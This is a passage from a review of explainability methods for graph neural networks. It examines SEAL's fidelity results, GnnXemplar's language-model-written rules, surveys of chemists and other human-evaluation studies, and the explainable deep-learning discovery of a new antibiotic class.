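| Dataset and score | SEAL, contributions masked | SEAL, features zeroed | Best baseline, features zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| hERG, Fidelity+ | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| hERG, Fidelity− | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
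| CYP2C9, Fidelity+ | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| CYP2C9, Fidelity− | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

With features zeroed for every method, SEAL still leads in necessity, but by less. Its lead in sufficiency disappears on hERG and reverses on CYP2C9. The tie on hERG is uninformative because SEAL and all six baselines scored 0.49. The networks probably assigned nearly all the stripped molecules to one class, whichever atoms remained.

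Musiał and colleagues defend masking contributions because it avoids out-of-distribution inputs. This is a real advantage, but masking contributions also makes the test easier to pass. When the prediction is positive, keeping only the largest positive contributions will usually leave the total positive. In the nitrobenzene example, keeping only the nitro group's contribution gives 2.9 − 0.1 = 2.8, which still means "mutagenic". SEAL also computed that contribution from the whole molecule, so it still includes any information that reached the nitro group from the ring. The test therefore can't detect leaks between fragments, because it checks only the final addition.

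For solubility, the main comparison did zero the features for every method. Keeping only the top 10% of atoms changed SEAL's prediction by 0.64 on average and every baseline's by more than 5. The solubility values are standardised, so a change of 5 is five standard deviations, and GIN's outputs on the stripped molecules were probably meaningless. The result is therefore better evidence that SEAL's predictions are robust to missing atoms than that its explanations are more faithful.

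In October 2026, Lopes Almeida and Pöhner, still citing the 2025 preprint, described SEAL's attributions as more causally faithful. The comparison with equal masking supports this claim for necessity but not for sufficiency.

### Which tasks suit a fixed list of fragments

A fixed list works best when the label depends on local groups that the cutting rules leave whole, such as indole rings or the pterin head. Researchers who know some of the relevant patterns can check this before training by counting how often each pattern stays whole in a single fragment. If the rules split an important pattern, Lopes Almeida and Pöhner suggest using a coarser set of rules, such as RECAP, or protecting known groups from being cut.

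The proposed network takes fragments as its input. Each fragment is one node whose features are the sum of its atoms' features, and an ordinary GNN processes the resulting graph. This reduces the average BACE molecule from 34 nodes to seven and did not generally reduce accuracy. Across four tasks and four types of GNN, the fragment version scored higher than the atom version in 11 of 16 comparisons. Three of those 11 were on PTR1 and are weak evidence, because every model there had a larger squared error than a constant prediction would have.

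The results differed between properties. The next table gives the best Matthews correlation for each version, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Best atom model | Best fragment model |
|---|---|---|
| BACE | 0.530 | 0.587 |
| BBBP | 0.291 | 0.186 |

Lopes Almeida and Pöhner attribute the BBBP result to the fact that crossing the blood–brain barrier depends on characteristics of the whole molecule, such as its polar surface area. The evidence is mixed, since fragments did slightly better with two of the four types of GNN. A whole-molecule property can also be additive, and they calculate polar surface area by summing over atoms. A network could then predict well from fragments, but highlighting one of them would explain little, because many contribute. BRICS also finds no bond to cut in 12.9% of the BBBP molecules, so those molecules can't have a fragment-level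 explanation.

Outside chemistry, there may be no useful list of motifs to start from. In *GNNXEMPLAR*, Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) consider node classification in large graphs, such as citation and financial networks, where each node has so many attributes that the same subgraph with identical attributes rarely occurs twice. Even if every node had just ten independent yes-or-no attributes, each equally likely to be yes or no, two given three-node paths would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of matching in every attribute.

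Searching for motifs also takes much more computation as graphs grow. Finding one graph inside another is NP-hard in general, and even a small pattern could be in many places in a large graph. Testing every ordered choice of five nodes would take up to about 10 million checks in a 25-atom molecule, but 400 quadrillion in CiteSeer, which has 3,312 papers. Practical algorithms skip most of these checks, but Armgaan and colleagues report that existing class-level explainers often fail to scale to large graphs. Even if the search finished, the results would be hard to read, because a single node can have thousands of others within two steps.

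GnnXemplar replaces exact matches with similarity in the network's embedding space. Its exemplars are nodes that appear among the nearest neighbours of many other nodes with the same predicted class. A greedy search adds the exemplar that covers the most new nodes at each step, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage. To save time, GnnXemplar can estimate coverage from a random sample. About 3,000 nodes are enough to estimate one node's coverage to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the graph.

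A language model then writes a rule for each exemplar as a short program, revises the rule based on its errors, and translates it into plain English. In a payment network, for example, a rule might classify accounts as fraudulent if they average less than $100 per transaction, make more than ten transactions a week, and transact at a different frequency from most of their neighbours, which a fixed list of shapes could not express. But GnnXemplar selects rules by how well they reproduce the network's predictions, so even an accurate rule may not describe how the network made them.

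## Whether people understand constrained explanations better

GnnXemplar translates its rules into English because Armgaan and colleagues expect people to find text easier to read than a large subgraph. Supporters of motifs similarly claim that whole fragments are easier to understand, and Musiał and colleagues cite research on how chemists reason to support this. Most papers assume that seeing a highlighted functional group helps chemists understand the network, but few test it. The fact that chemists think in functional groups isn't enough to show that the highlighting helps.

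Such a test could measure which explanation people prefer, or whether an explanation helps them predict the network's output on a new or altered molecule. It could also measure whether people make better decisions, such as catching more of the network's mistakes or choosing better compounds to synthesise.

These measures can give different results. If a network relies on bromine, chemists may still prefer an explanation that highlights a nitro group, and they would then wrongly expect the network to classify a molecule with bromine and no nitro group as harmless.

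### SEAL's survey of chemists

Musiał and colleagues surveyed people with at least a master's degree in chemistry about solubility in water. For each of 19 randomly selected compounds, participants saw nine versions of the molecule, each with about half of its atoms marked in red. They chose the version that best highlighted the atoms responsible for increasing solubility.

Seven of the versions came from SEAL and six other explainers. The remaining two were controls, one with random atoms marked and one with random BRICS fragments. (The main text lists seven other explainers, which would make ten options instead of nine, but the appendix lists six.) The survey shuffled the options and hid the method names. If two explainers marked the same atoms, another random explanation replaced the duplicate.

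SEAL got the most votes for 14 of the 19 compounds. The paper reports five wins for Deconvolution and Integrated Gradients, three for Input × Gradient, and none for GNNExplainer, Saliency and Guided Backpropagation. The wins total more than 19, probably because of ties or because methods that marked the same atoms shared a win.

If every option had an equal chance of winning, SEAL would have won about two questions, so luck can't explain its result. However, the paper doesn't report the number of participants. If there were only five, a single vote could have decided several of the questions. The paper also says that SEAL "significantly" outperformed the other methods but gives no significance test.

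### How much of the preference is for the shape?

The random BRICS fragments are the most important control because they have the same kind of shape as SEAL's explanations but contain no information from a network. The paper charts the votes for each compound, but its text doesn't report how either control did.

Suppose SEAL received 40% of the votes, random fragments received 25%, and each of the other seven options received 5%. SEAL would lead each rival explainer by 35 percentage points, but random fragments would lead them by 20, so more than half of SEAL's advantage could come from the shape of its explanations. If random fragments had also received 5%, shape alone would explain none of the advantage.

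SEAL's 14 wins suggest indirectly that the chemists cared about which fragments it had selected as well as about shape. If they had cared only about shape, SEAL and the random fragments would have been equally likely to win each question, and SEAL would have won 14 or more about 3% of the time. This calculation is rough because some of the wins may have been ties.

The requirement to mark half the atoms may also have favoured SEAL. A hydroxyl group, for example, usually makes a molecule more soluble, but its oxygen is its only non-hydrogen atom. An explainer that ranks this oxygen first still has to mark many other atoms, which may be scattered across the molecule. SEAL's extra atoms mostly belong to whole fragments, which look tidier.

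### A question about the molecule

In their survey, Musiał and colleagues asked chemists what makes the compound soluble, not what the network used to predict its solubility. They told participants to judge only plausibility, and the questions they describe didn't include the network's prediction. The chemists therefore couldn't judge faithfulness. If a network wrongly treated long carbon chains as a sign of high solubility, a faithful explainer would probably lose the vote.

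The options probably also explained two different networks, as in the paper's main experiments, so the chemists may have preferred what SEAL had learned rather than how it presented its explanations.

The paper's abstract concludes that SEAL's explanations are "more intuitive and trustworthy" to experts. The survey supports "intuitive", at least for solubility. It can't show whether chemists would be right to trust the explanations.

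### Other surveys and ratings

*Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar survey about film reviews, which it represents as graphs of connected words. Participants were told whether a review was positive or negative and chose the best explanations of why. The instructions said that a good explanation should identify the rational cause of the sentiment, and gave "ordeal" as the deciding word in one negative review. Each participant answered 10 of the 32 questions. As in SEAL's survey, people could answer by reading the review, without thinking about the network.

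Armgaan and colleagues showed 60 participants five explanations each, both as text and as subgraphs. Participants preferred the text in 200 of the 300 comparisons, and 45 of the 60 chose text more often. The preference for text was statistically significant for four of the five questions.

This suggests that motifs aren't the only way to make an explanation easier to read. But the study was motivated by dense neighbourhoods whose nodes have many attributes. These are much harder to understand than a nitro group on a ring, so chemists might well prefer a drawing of the molecule.

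In other studies, people rate explanations. In *GraphXAIN* (2024), which presents explanations as written narratives, 20 machine-learning and data-science practitioners rated three methods on qualities such as understanding, trust, satisfaction and convincingness. Convincingness is desirable only if the explanation is correct, and a fluent account of the wrong reason could score well on all these scales.

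In *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025), the paper's own authors rated explanations from their method, GSPELL, against those from GNNExplainer on ten node-classification tasks, including predictions about scientific articles. They hid which method had produced each explanation, but they may still have recognised GSPELL's output.

*Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) comes closest to measuring prediction. Participants saw the original graph around a node, a smaller explanation subgraph and two counterfactuals, with nodes coloured by the network's predictions. To avoid bias, the researchers presented the survey as an evaluation of a graph-based search engine and recruited people who had used Google Scholar.

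For one question, participants rated how well the subgraph reproduced the prediction for the full graph. The paper calls this "simulatability", a term that usually refers to whether people can predict a model's output. Participants only gave ratings, so someone could rate a subgraph highly and still be unable to predict the network's next output.

No published study appears to test whether motif-based explanations help people predict a GNN's output or detect its errors better than unrestricted explanations do.

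### GCExplainer puts the user in charge of the settings

Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) describe *GCExplainer* as "human-in-the-loop" because the user controls two of its settings. The phrase does not refer to testing on people. GCExplainer groups the node vectors from the network's last message-passing layer into $k$ clusters and treats each cluster as a concept. To show what a concept means, it draws the surroundings of several typical nodes, up to $n$ steps away. The user chooses $k$ and $n$.

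On BA-Shapes, Magister and colleagues got the best results with $k = 10$ and $n = 2$. With only five clusters, different concepts ended up in the same cluster. When they increased $n$ to 3, the drawings included parts of the base graph as well as the house, which made the concept harder to recognise.

Two automatic scores, completeness and purity, are used to evaluate the concepts. Completeness is the accuracy of a simple classifier given only the concept each input belongs to. Completeness averaged 0.753 across the datasets. Purity measures how many nodes and edges must change to turn one drawing of a concept into another, so a score of 0 means the drawings are identical.

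Neither score measures whether a person understands the concept. Completeness doesn't depend on $n$, so it would stay the same if the drawings were too large to read. Purity measures how consistent the drawings are, but identical drawings can still mean nothing to a chemist. Magister and colleagues also used their knowledge of the planted house to decide which values of $n$ to try, and a user exploring an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't have that knowledge.

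### Testing prediction instead of asking for opinions

Researchers have run more demanding tests on image and text classifiers. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), participants studied five images and then predicted the classifier's output on seven new ones. One group saw explanations with the five images and another saw none. A third group saw maps that highlighted the visually striking parts of each image but contained no information about the classifier.

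These uninformative maps made participants worse at predicting the classifier's output than people who had seen no explanation. They are the closest equivalent to the random BRICS fragments in SEAL's survey, since both can look reasonable while showing nothing about the model. A study of molecules could test whether random fragments mislead chemists, rather than only whether chemists like them.

*CRAFT* (2022) applies this design to ACE, the image-explanation method that GCExplainer adapts to graphs, so the same test should be possible for GCExplainer's concepts. Participants could study several molecules alongside their concepts and the network's predictions, then predict the network's output on new molecules.

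Better explanations may not improve people's performance on every task. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), 173 participants guessed the predictions of text classifiers and then edited the text to make the classifiers less confident. None of the explanations improved their guesses. But explanations of the whole model helped them edit text for BERT, a language model, and word weights helped them edit text for a simpler classifier.

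Similarly, a motif explanation might help a chemist decide which group to change in a familiar molecule, even if it doesn't help them predict the model's output for an unfamiliar one. A study that measured only prediction could miss this benefit.

Another useful test would be whether explanations help people detect a network's errors. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) asked 98 people with no knowledge of the subject to judge whether an image classifier was right. Participants saw the image and three similar examples, selected by one of two methods. A version for molecules could compare motif explanations with unrestricted masks, random fragments and no explanation. It would need to include molecules that the network misclassified, especially ones where it relied on a shortcut.

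Such studies can be inexpensive. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* cost about $4,000, but its participants were online workers, and chemists would be harder to recruit.

### From substructures to antibiotics

The best evidence that restricted explanations can be useful comes from drug discovery. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong and colleagues (2024) tested 39,312 compounds for antibiotic activity and toxicity to human cells. They then trained GNNs on the results to predict these properties for about 12 million other compounds.

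For compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, they looked for a "rationale", a part of the molecule that the network also predicts to be active. They used Monte Carlo tree search, as SubgraphX does, removing outer bonds and whole rings step by step, so what remains is connected and has no partial rings. This restriction is looser than a fixed list of motifs, which is useful for finding a class of antibiotics that nobody has listed.

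Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Compounds active against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* were especially common in the structural classes identified from the rationales. One class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, and reduced MRSA infections in mice.

These results are much stronger evidence of practical value than a preference survey. The rationales gave the researchers a structural class to investigate instead of a long list of separate compounds. But the experiment evaluated the whole process, including the network's predictions and the researchers' judgement. Chemists might have found the same class by grouping the highest-scoring compounds by shared structure. To isolate the benefit of the explanations, one could give two teams the same predictions, show the rationales to only one team, and compare the compounds they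 choose.

The laboratory results also don't prove that the rationales were faithful. Suppose every compound in a class contains the same two groups, and the network relies mainly on one of them while the rationale shows the other. The compounds would kill the same bacteria whichever group the explainer highlighted. The search checks that the network gives the rationale a high score, but this tests only whether the rationale is sufficient.

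A failed compound also would not prove that its explanation was unfaithful, because the explainer might have correctly identified the group that led the network to make a bad prediction.

The distinction matters when chemists modify a promising compound. *A Framework for Evaluating Explainable AI in Antimicrobial Drug Discovery* warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can lead them to make the wrong changes, though it presents this as a risk, not an experimental result. For example, chemists who believed that the highlighted group was essential might keep it in every new version and spend months changing the rest of the molecule. They could test this belief early by replacing the group in a few compounds and checking whether the network's predictions or the laboratory results changed.
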